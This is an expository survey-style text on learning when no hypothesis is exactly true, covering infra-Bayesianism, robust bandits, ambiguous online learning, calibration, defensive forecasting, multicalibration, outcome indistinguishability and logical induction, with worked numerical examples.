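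The ball turns out not to be yellow. Once the learner updates each distribution separately, the chance that the ball is red lies between 1/3, if all 60 unknown balls are black, and 1, if none are. Guessing red is now worth at least $30, while guessing black may be worth nothing, so the learner switches to red, although it had planned to guess black in this situation. The worst case for black is now an urn with no black balls. Such an urn would have 60 yellow balls, so the learner would probably have been paid before it had to guess, but the separate updates discard this information.

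Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, repairs the update by keeping two things for each distribution. The first is the original weight m of each outcome that is still possible, without rescaling the weights to sum to 1. The second is an offset b, which is the expected payoff from the outcomes that have been ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls such a pair an a-measure, and notes that the offset distinguishes the theory from a direct use of credal sets. The value of an action is now

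value of a = min over (m, b) of [ m(payoff of a) + b ]

where m(payoff of a) is the sum of the payoffs multiplied by their weights.

If the urn has y yellow balls, the offset is y dollars. Guessing red is worth 30 + y dollars, which is $30 in the worst case. Guessing black is worth (60 − y) + y dollars, which is always $60, so the learner keeps to its plan. The full update also rescales the values, but this does not change which action is best.

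In exchange, the learner's choice depends on payoffs it can no longer receive. If a yellow ball had paid nothing, the offsets would all be zero, and guessing red would have been the best plan before and after the draw. Two learners with the same initial credal set and evidence may therefore act differently if a yellow ball would have paid them different amounts. This means an infra-Bayesian has to keep part of its goals with its beliefs, which a Bayesian does not need to do.

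### Robust bandits

Kosoy's 2024 thesis applies credal sets to bandit problems, where the actions are called "arms". Each hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) of outcome distributions to every arm x. In each round, the learner picks an arm, and an adversary then picks any distribution in h*(x), where h* is the true hypothesis. The adversary may use the whole history. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and receives a reward r that depends on the arm and the outcome in a known way. Its regret over T rounds is

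T · V* − expected total reward

V* = max over x of min over P in h*(x) of E_P[r]

Here V* is the most that a learner who knew h*, but not the adversary's choices, could guarantee in each round.

In one example, a city adjusts its traffic lights every day. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, another from the district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each hypothesis specifies the average number of trips on the third road and the average total from the district, but not how residents divide between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Suppose each cycle of the lights lasts 60 seconds and the district produces twice as many trips as the third road. Giving both directions 30 seconds of green at each crossing then minimises the worst-case waiting time, and the total wait is the same however the residents divide.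 If everyone went to the beach one day, other settings would have been better, but this definition of regret does not count the difference.

In general, a learner cannot have a useful guarantee on its regret against the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments in which this regret must grow exponentially with the number of steps in an episode. Comparing the learner with the worst-case value instead avoids this result.

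Kosoy's algorithm keeps the set of hypotheses that fit the average outcomes so far. It selects the hypothesis in this set with the highest worst-case reward and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the set. The learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what can happen under it. If the average reward at least matches the selected hypothesis's worst case, the learner loses nothing. If it falls clearly short, the outcomes contradict the hypothesis.

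The regret of this algorithm grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the bound does not depend on the number of arms. It applies when each hypothesis consists of linear equations about the average outcome, such as a fixed total number of trips. Kosoy reports that simple hypotheses that only set a limit on the average reward often have poor regret bounds. The bound also weakens when the solutions to the equations run nearly parallel to the edge of the set of possible outcomes, because a small error in the equations can then greatly change the worst case.

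Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to other decision problems and improve this bound from quadratic to linear in the dimension of the hypothesis class. They also treat environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each action leads to a credal set of next states and rewards. Over T episodes, the regret is of order H · √(S³ · A · T), again ignoring logarithms. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants too, for about the first two million episodes this bound is larger than the regret of a learner that earns no reward, so it guarantees nothing.

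### Predicting a set of labels

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies a simpler problem without probabilities. The title uses "ambiguous" in a third sense, for inputs that may properly have more than one label. Each hypothesis h assigns an input x a set h(x) of permitted labels. The learner predicts a set α and then sees one label y, and it succeeds if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x)

The first part requires the prediction to include the label that occurs. The second part requires it to exclude every label that the true hypothesis rules out, so the learner cannot succeed by predicting every label.

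One of Kosoy's examples is the syntax of a programming language. If a Python file begins with "2=", the next character must be another "=". After "2==", it could be "3" or "x", among others, but not "#". A learner that predicts only digits after "2==" makes an overconfidence mistake if an "x" follows. If it predicts every character on the keyboard, it makes an underconfidence mistake, because it has included "#". It can't detect the underconfidence mistake from that round, since it sees only the character that occurred and not the list of permitted ones.

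Ordinary online learning with full feedback has two possible growth rates when the sequence is realizable, depending on whether the Littlestone dimension is finite. The hidden mistakes add a third. Kosoy proves that, with finitely many labels, the best worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds behaves in one of three ways:

- The number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit.
- It grows as √N, up to logarithmic factors.
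- It grows in proportion to N.

The middle rate appears when there are infinitely many numbered switches, one of which always gives the label 1 while the others may give 0 or 1. For each switch that comes up, the learner must predict either {1} or {0, 1}. It makes an underconfidence mistake each time it predicts {0, 1} for the switch that always gives 1. If it predicts {1} for any other switch, it makes an overconfidence mistake when that switch gives 0.

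Suppose the learner predicts {0, 1} until a switch has given 1 in each of its first m appearances, and then predicts {1} until the switch gives 0. It makes at most m mistakes on the special switch. An adversary needs more than m rounds to cause a mistake on any other switch and can do so only once per switch, so it causes fewer than N/m such mistakes in N rounds. With m = √N, the learner makes at most 2√N mistakes in total, or 2,000 in a million rounds. Kosoy proves that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 1,000. If the learner saw the whole set h*(x) after every round, it would make only one mistake, because it could predict {0, 1} for each new switch and remember the answer.

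For a finite class, the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, however long the sequence. The enumeration algorithm in KWIK learning has the same limit, because in both problems a single label may rule out only one hypothesis. The halving algorithm's limit is far lower, at log₂|H|.

### Whether this removes realizability

These results still assume realizability. Kosoy and Pathak write that the class "contains a ground truth hypothesis", though that hypothesis specifies the environment only partially. Appel and Kosoy claim that the assumption becomes "much weaker and more realistic". In ambiguous online learning, even the definition of a mistake refers to a true hypothesis. Kosoy leaves open the case where the class contains no true hypothesis, and reports that preliminary attempts suggest the classical methods do not apply.

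A learner can always satisfy the assumption by adding a hypothesis that permits everything. This hypothesis is certain to be true, but it guarantees only what the learner could have secured without knowing anything. The strength of the learner's guarantee therefore depends on how much the strongest true hypothesis in the class rules out. A partial hypothesis can omit a feature of the world and still be true, whereas a single distribution that misses that feature is false.

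The learner can still claim too much or too little. Suppose one even-numbered bit in a thousand is a 1. The original hypothesis is then false, and a learner that discards it at the first exception loses a useful pattern. A weaker hypothesis might give each even-numbered bit at least a 99% chance of being 0, whatever came before. This is true if the exceptions occur independently, but not if they come in long, predictable runs. A still weaker hypothesis could allow for runs, but it would give the learner less to rely on. A class can include all three, since the guarantees apply to every true hypothesis in it.

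### Caution, vacuous sets and computing cost

Critics of worst-case reasoning object that it makes a learner too cautious, since the world is rarely adversarial. Appel and Kosoy reply that several hypotheses may be true at once, and that a learner with low regret against all of them will do about as well as the most favourable one guarantees. Suppose one action always earns 0.7 and another always earns 0.9. If the only true hypothesis in the class is that the first earns at least 0.7 and the second at least 0.6, the learner may take the first action forever without regret. If the class also contains the true hypothesis that the second earns at least 0.9, low regret requires the learner to earn about 0.9. The reply therefore works only if the class contains a hypothesis that describes the favourable feature of the world, because otherwise the learner can have low regret without discovering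 that feature.

A hypothesis can also be true but useless. Knowing that the even-numbered bits are 0 does not help an agent that earns money by predicting the odd-numbered ones. Its worst-case guarantee is the same as if it knew nothing, and the best it can do is toss a coin. If a hypothesis allows every action to end in the same disaster, a rule that compares actions by their worst cases cannot choose between them.

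A weak claim about the world can still be useful. Kosoy and Pathak point out that the distributions available to a "smoothed" adversary, which is not allowed to concentrate its choices too much, form a credal set. For the cut-off learner, this limit rules out the adversary that keeps halving the remaining range, because hitting an ever-smaller gap would require choices that are too concentrated. Earlier work has shown that the limit makes online learning as easy as learning from random examples.

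Computation is a harder problem, because a hypothesis that is short to state can take a lot of work to use. The learner has to find the worst case for each arm and then the arm with the best worst case. Appel and Kosoy do not offer an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found one for the case where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and the hypotheses are linear equations. Their learner summarises what it has learned in an ellipsoid, an oval region that it enlarges when the average outcome for an arm falls too far outside. It can ignore possibilities that the adversary never uses, so it does not need to learn every part of the true hypothesis.

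Their first version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking the average. Its regret was of order T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second version checks after every round and changes arms as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which lowers the order to √T, or 1,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI.

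The problem becomes NP-hard if it is changed slightly so that the outcomes fill a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list) or the arms fill a general shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for a learner that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. Partial hypotheses therefore reduce the memory a bounded learner needs more reliably than they reduce its computing time.

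### When the sets may be wrong too

Economists have studied agents that are unsure which of their models to use and also suspect that all of them are false. In 2019, Massimo Marinacci and Filippo Massari asked when learning removes the uncertainty about which model to use. Their agent has several priors over the same models, and their conditions cover both correct and misspecified models.

When every hypothesis an agent considers is false, its priors may lead to the same conclusion or keep disagreeing. Suppose an agent considers only two probabilities of heads for a coin, 1/4 and 3/4, and has two priors, one giving 3/4 a weight of 10% and the other 90%. If the true probability is 0.6, both posteriors converge on 3/4, so the disagreement disappears even though 3/4 is wrong. If the coin is fair, the posteriors return to 10% and 90% whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, so the disagreement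 keeps coming back. Agreement between the posteriors is therefore not evidence that either hypothesis is true.

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Marinacci proposed a decision rule for an agent that treats its models as approximations. The agent considers distributions outside its set C, but it adds a penalty that grows with their KL divergence from the nearest model:

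value of a = min over p of [ E_p[payoff of a] + λ · min over q in C of D(p, q) ]

A large λ means the agent trusts its models, and as λ grows without limit, the rule becomes maxmin over C. For the second of Ellsberg's urns, where the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, maxmin values a $100 bet on red at $40. With λ at $100, the sum of the expected payoff and the penalty is lowest when the chance of red is about 20%, which lies outside the set. The expected payoff is then about $19.70 and the penalty about $9.50, so the bet is worth about $29. Even the first urn's bet falls from $50 to about $38, because the agent does not fully trust the count of 50 red balls.

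Unlike the theorems about robust bandits, this rule gives an agent some protection when every distribution in its set is false. How much protection it gets depends on λ, which the agent has to choose. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Giacomo Lanzani makes the agent's concern depend on how well its models have explained the data so far. The agent becomes less cautious when its models fit well and more cautious when it keeps seeing results they don't explain. In the long run, it may behave like an ordinary Bayesian, follow a maxmin rule or stay concerned about misspecification, depending on whether its models are false and how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied with them.

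The agent's behaviour may also cycle. A cautious action can produce data that the models explain well, which makes the agent confident enough to try a bolder one. If the models explain those results badly, the agent loses confidence and returns to the cautious action.

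## Judging predictions by bounded tests

A learner can drop the requirement that even a partial hypothesis be true, and require only that its predictions pass every test in a limited family. The tests may be checks on past frequencies, betting strategies or short programs. The guarantees then depend on which tests the learner can run, and do not require any of its hypotheses to be the true source.

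### Calibration on any sequence

Calibration is the best-known test of this kind. To score a record of forecasts, one groups the rounds by the forecast p and compares p with how often the label was 1:

calibration score = Σ (share of rounds with forecast p) · (frequency of 1 in those rounds − p)²

A forecaster is calibrated on a sequence if this score tends to zero. By the diagonal argument, no deterministic forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can be if it randomizes its forecasts and the source cannot see the random draw in advance.

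Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin in each round to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. The source can take the coin toss into account but must output the label before the coin lands, so it can't always output 1 when the forecast is 0.49 and 0 when it is 0.51. If it outputs 1 half the time, 1s follow each forecast about half the time, and both forecasts are off by about 0.01. If it outputs 1 more often, the forecaster can raise both forecasts. Calibration is a much weaker requirement than predicting each bit correctly, so random guessing helps here even though it did not help with that task.

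Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of rounds. Nature picks a sequence of 0s and 1s, the forecaster picks a forecasting rule, and the forecaster's loss is its calibration score. If Nature had to announce the probability of each sequence in advance, the forecaster could work out the chance of a 1 in each round and forecast that chance to the nearest tenth, and its score would be low. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, some random mixture of rules gives the forecaster an equally low expected score on every sequence, even without the announcement.

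The proof shows that this mixture exists but gives no practical way to find it. With 11 possible forecasts and only ten rounds, the forecaster has about 10^1065 rules to mix. Later work found much simpler methods. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, report randomised strategies for calibration to within a fixed tolerance. The error shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds, and Gupta and Ramdas prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

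A calibrated forecast may still be uninformative. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One always gives a 50% chance of rain, and the other gives 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days. Both are perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who gave 90% on rainy days and 10% on dry days would fail the calibration test, although those forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%.

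Additional tests can reject the constant forecast. A checking rule selects certain rounds using what has happened so far, and the forecasts must match the frequencies in those rounds too. If it rains every other day, checking odd and even days separately is enough to reject the constant forecast. If two wet days alternate with two dry ones, that check is not enough, because half of the odd days and half of the even days are wet. A rule that selects the days after two dry ones does reject the forecast, because those days are always wet. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a randomising forecaster can eventually satisfy any countable list of such rules, including every rule that a computer can run.

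This calibration is still weaker than merging of opinions, the convergence a Bayesian gets when its prior contains a grain of truth. Foster and Vohra explain that a calibrated forecaster's predictions will eventually be consistent with past outcomes, whereas merging makes predictions agree with future outcomes.

### Choosing a forecast that no bet can beat

In *Defensive Forecasting*, a paper from 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer replace the minimax argument with a short calculation. A test is a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. Before each round, the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p that the forecaster might make. The forecaster then picks p, the label y appears, and the sceptic's capital changes by

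S(p) · (y − p)

A positive stake is a bet on 1 and a negative stake is a bet on 0. If the sceptic gets rich, the forecasts were bad. But if S varies continuously with p, the forecaster can always prevent any gain, whatever the label turns out to be:

- If S(1) is zero or positive, it forecasts 1. The sceptic is betting on 1 at a price of 1, so it cannot gain.
- If S(0) is zero or negative, it forecasts 0, and the sceptic again cannot gain.
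- Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere between them. The forecaster picks that point, and the sceptic has nothing at stake.

Suppose a forecaster has given a forecast of 0.2 in 35 rounds, of which 18 had the label 1, and a forecast of 0.8 in 30 rounds, of which 15 had the label 1. The sceptic keeps two totals. The sum of the errors y − p is 11 for the low forecasts and −9 for the high ones, which makes 2. The sum of p · (y − p), which gives more weight to high forecasts, is 2.2 − 7.2, or −5. The sceptic bets that these errors will continue, with a stake of

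S(p) = 2 − 5p

If the forecaster predicts 0.2 again, the stake is 1, and the sceptic gains 0.8 if the label is 1 and loses 0.2 if it is 0. If the forecaster predicts 0.8, the stake is −2, and the sceptic gains 1.6 if the label is 0 and loses 0.4 if it is 1. The forecaster therefore predicts 0.4, where the stake is zero and the sceptic can neither gain nor lose.

After the round, both totals change. If we treat them as the two coordinates of a vector, then

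new length² = old length² + 2 · S(p) · (y − p) + (1 + p²) · (y − p)²

The forecaster's choice of p ensures that the middle term is never positive, and the last term is at most 2. If the forecaster has used this method from the start, neither total can exceed √(2T) after T rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the average of either kind of error is at most about 0.014. These bounds hold wherever the labels come from.

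*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) extends the method to any list of d tests, each of which weights the errors by a continuous function of the forecast and by any function of the input. The forecaster finds the zero of S by repeatedly halving the range, and the work per round grows roughly in proportion to d. If each weight is at most 1, the bound on the average error over T rounds is √(d/T), so the guarantee weakens as tests are added. With 10,000 tests and a million rounds, the bound is 0.1.

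The method also lets a deterministic forecaster cope with the source that outputs 1 whenever the forecast is below one half. Its forecasts approach one half, and a continuous test cannot treat 0.4999 and 0.5001 very differently, so the test can gain almost nothing by betting against them. Vovk and colleagues note that an observer who reads the forecasts with limited precision could not detect the fault either. According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Levin, who helped develop Solomonoff's theory, had essentially introduced this continuous approach earlier. A forecaster that must also pass sharp tests can round at random, for example by announcing 0.43 as 0.4 with probability 0.7 and as 0.5 with probability 0.3.

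With too few tests, the method can produce absurd forecasts. Perdomo and Recht show that if the only test compares the average forecast with the average label, the forecaster repeats the previous label. The two averages then differ by at most 1/T, which is nearly the best possible. But if the labels alternate between 0 and 1, this forecaster is completely wrong in every round after the first.

### Many groups and many tests

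When the examples are i.i.d., a learner can apply the same kind of tests to a whole batch. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) worried that a lender's predictor could be calibrated for a disadvantaged group as a whole and still be unfair to its creditworthy members, by giving everyone in the group the same low score. They call a predictor multicalibrated for a collection C of groups if it is calibrated, to within a tolerance α, on every group in C. The groups may overlap, and C may contain every group that a certain kind of simple program can pick out.

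Their algorithm starts with any predictor and searches for a group in which people given the same forecast v have an average outcome far from v. It changes those forecasts to that average, then searches again. Each correction brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities in squared distance, so the process has to stop.

In the running example, numbers from 20 up to 70 have the label 1, and the rest have the label 0. Suppose the learner uses cut-offs only to define groups, one for the numbers below each multiple of 5. It starts by forecasting 0.5 for every number, which is calibrated on the whole range because half of the labels are 1. In the group below 20, every label is 0, so the learner lowers those forecasts to 0. In the group below 70, the numbers still at 0.5 all have the label 1, so it raises their forecasts to 1. Only the numbers from 70 up are then left at 0.5, and it lowers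 those to 0. After these three corrections, the learner predicts every label correctly, whereas the best single cut-off is wrong on 20% of numbers.

The result depends on where the groups end. If the interval began at 22 instead, no group would separate 21 from 24. A forecast of 0.6 for every number from 20 to 25 would then pass all the tests, because three fifths of those numbers are labeled 1.

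The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a bound of order

log|C| / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest share of the population that a group may have. With α and γ both at 0.1 and 2^20 groups, that is about 140 million examples, ignoring constants. Squaring the number of groups to 2^40 doubles the number of examples, but it multiplies the running time by about a million, because the general algorithm checks the groups one by one. A faster search is possible if the groups have a suitable structure. In general, though, finding a group on which the predictor fails is as hard as a weak form of agnostic learning, which already defeats efficient algorithms for many classes. The approach removes the need for a true hypothesis but not the difficulty of the search.

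Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, generalise from groups to arbitrary programs. A test A receives a person's data together with an outcome, which is either the real one or one drawn at random using the predictor's forecast. The predictor passes if A accepts both kinds almost equally often:

| P(A accepts, real outcome) − P(A accepts, simulated outcome) | ≤ ε

A predictor that passes these tests may still be far from the truth. Suppose half of all people are certain to have label 1 and the rest are certain to have label 0, but no efficient program can tell the two groups apart. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone then passes every efficient test, although it is wrong about every person. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can therefore produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection can expose. This also makes the definition appealing for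 a bounded learner, which could not have used the true rule anyway.

The size of predictor needed to pass the tests depends heavily on what information the tests receive. If each test receives only the person, the outcome and perhaps the forecast for that person, a predictor of size about s/ε² is enough, where s is the size of the largest test. With ε at 0.1, the predictor is about 100 times as big as the largest test, ignoring constants. Passing tests that also receive the forecast is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.

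If a test may also query the predictor about other people, up to q times, the bound becomes

s · q^(O(1/ε²))

If the constant hidden in the exponent is 1, this bound is about 10^30 times s even for two queries and an ε of 0.1. It is larger still if the test may read the predictor's code. Neither bound depends on how complicated the true source is.

Some growth of this kind is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues divide the inputs into levels, with labels that are harder to compute at each successive level. A test that can query the predictor uses the predictor's answers at one level to check those at the next, which takes far less work than computing them. The tests therefore need little computation, but a predictor that passes them all has to compute the labels at the hardest level. If a standard conjecture about the difficulty of counting certain patterns in networks holds, no predictor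 can do this with an amount of computation polynomial in the amount the tests use and in 1/ε.

### A market in unproved statements

Ordinary Bayesian updating handles logical uncertainty badly. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces the prior with a market. Every day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and the market sets prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays 1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. The price serves as the learner's probability for that statement.

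The tests are traders, programs that decide each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. Their trades must vary continuously with the prices, like the sceptic's stakes. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A loss or gain is possible if the theorem prover has not yet ruled it out. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. The main theorem is that, for any theorem prover of this kind, a computer can produce prices that meet the criterion.

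A market that no trader can exploit has many good habits of reasoning. Suppose a statement is priced at 0.7 and its negation at 0.5. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.20. Only one of the shares can ever pay out, and it pays 1, so the trader makes at least 0.20 without risk. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could exploit the market, so the two prices must eventually add up to about 1. Similar arguments show that every price converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.

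Market prices must also reflect patterns before proofs are available. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues that if prices fail to reflect a pattern in logic that some polynomial-time method can identify, a trader can use the pattern to exploit the market. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 on every input but takes an extremely long time to run, and the market trades on the statements that it outputs 1 on input 1, on input 2, and so on. If their prices stayed near 0.5, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect 1 and then buy another. It would gain 0.5 each time and never risk more than 0.5. The prices of new statements in the series must therefore approach 1 long before the statements are proved.

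When statements have no usable pattern, their prices approach the fraction that are true. For example, suppose the statements concern digits of π too remote to compute, and no efficient method predicts those digits better than chance. The price of "this digit is a 7" should then approach 0.1.

Self-reference causes no contradiction either, even for a statement that its own price today is below one half. Such a statement is true if its price is below one half and false otherwise. The prices of these statements approach one half on successive days, as the forecasts did against the source that reversed them. Continuous traders cannot profit from the small differences that remain.

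The criterion does not need a true hypothesis because no trader has to describe the whole of mathematics. Each can trade on one pattern and stay out of the market otherwise, like the gamblers in Kosoy's method for incomplete models.

The known construction is far too slow to use. It gives the traders limited budgets, combines their trades, and searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. For 20 statements, with prices in steps of 0.01, there are about 10^40 combinations to search. The criterion also doesn't guarantee good prices on any particular date, so it gives no assurance to a bounded learner that has to act tomorrow. A finite run of bad prices lets a trader make only a finite gain, so a market could set absurd prices for the first billion days and good ones after that, and still meet the criterion.

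### What the tests do not cover

Passing a test is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything. Sandroni considered tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of rounds and would very probably pass someone who knew the true probabilities. He proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the source can pass any such test with the same high probability on every sequence, as long as it knows the test and can randomise. Passing may take a great deal of computation, however. Foster and Vohra describe a fast test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra in which the labels encode a number followed by its factors. To pass it on every sequence, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which no known efficient algorithm can do. Comparing two forecasters is also easier than judging one alone, and if one of them knows the true probabilities, some tests can identify which.

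A forecaster may even pass a test without looking at the data. Perdomo and Recht consider a forecaster that must name an upper limit for each outcome and be right in 95% of rounds. It can name the highest possible value in 95% of rounds and the lowest possible value in the rest. The limits then hold at the required rate but are uninformative. To rule this out, the tests have to check the rate separately for different kinds of input and forecast, and someone has to choose which kinds.

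Good forecasts lead to good actions only under further conditions. Suppose a learner takes the action that would be best if the labels came from its forecasts. For bounded losses that satisfy a continuity condition, Perdomo and Recht prove that a defensive forecaster's regret over T rounds against the best fixed action is at most 2B√(2T), where B is the most the label can change any action's loss. If B is 1, the bound is about 2,800 over a million rounds. But it bounds ordinary regret, not policy regret, so it is little help when the learner's actions affect later labels.

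Tests also cannot correct a forecast about an action the learner never takes. In a prediction market, a bet on what would happen if the learner opened a certain door is void if the door stays closed. If the price wrongly implies a disaster behind the door, the learner keeps it closed, and traders who know better cannot profit because their bets are void. The learner is in the same position as AIXI with a dogmatic prior. Opening the door now and then would settle the bets, but it would bring on the disaster if the forecast were right.

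All these tests measure averages, so they can miss serious errors on rare inputs. Suppose ten inputs in a million are dangerous and a forecaster assigns each of them zero probability of danger. This changes its average error by only 0.00001. A test for just those ten inputs would not help the defensive forecaster much, because the forecaster's bound allows a total error of at least 1,000 over a million rounds, and the error on ten inputs cannot exceed 10. Multicalibration leaves out any group with a share smaller than γ. Lowering γ from one in ten to one in a million would protect much rarer groups but multiply the bound on the number of examples by about 30 million.
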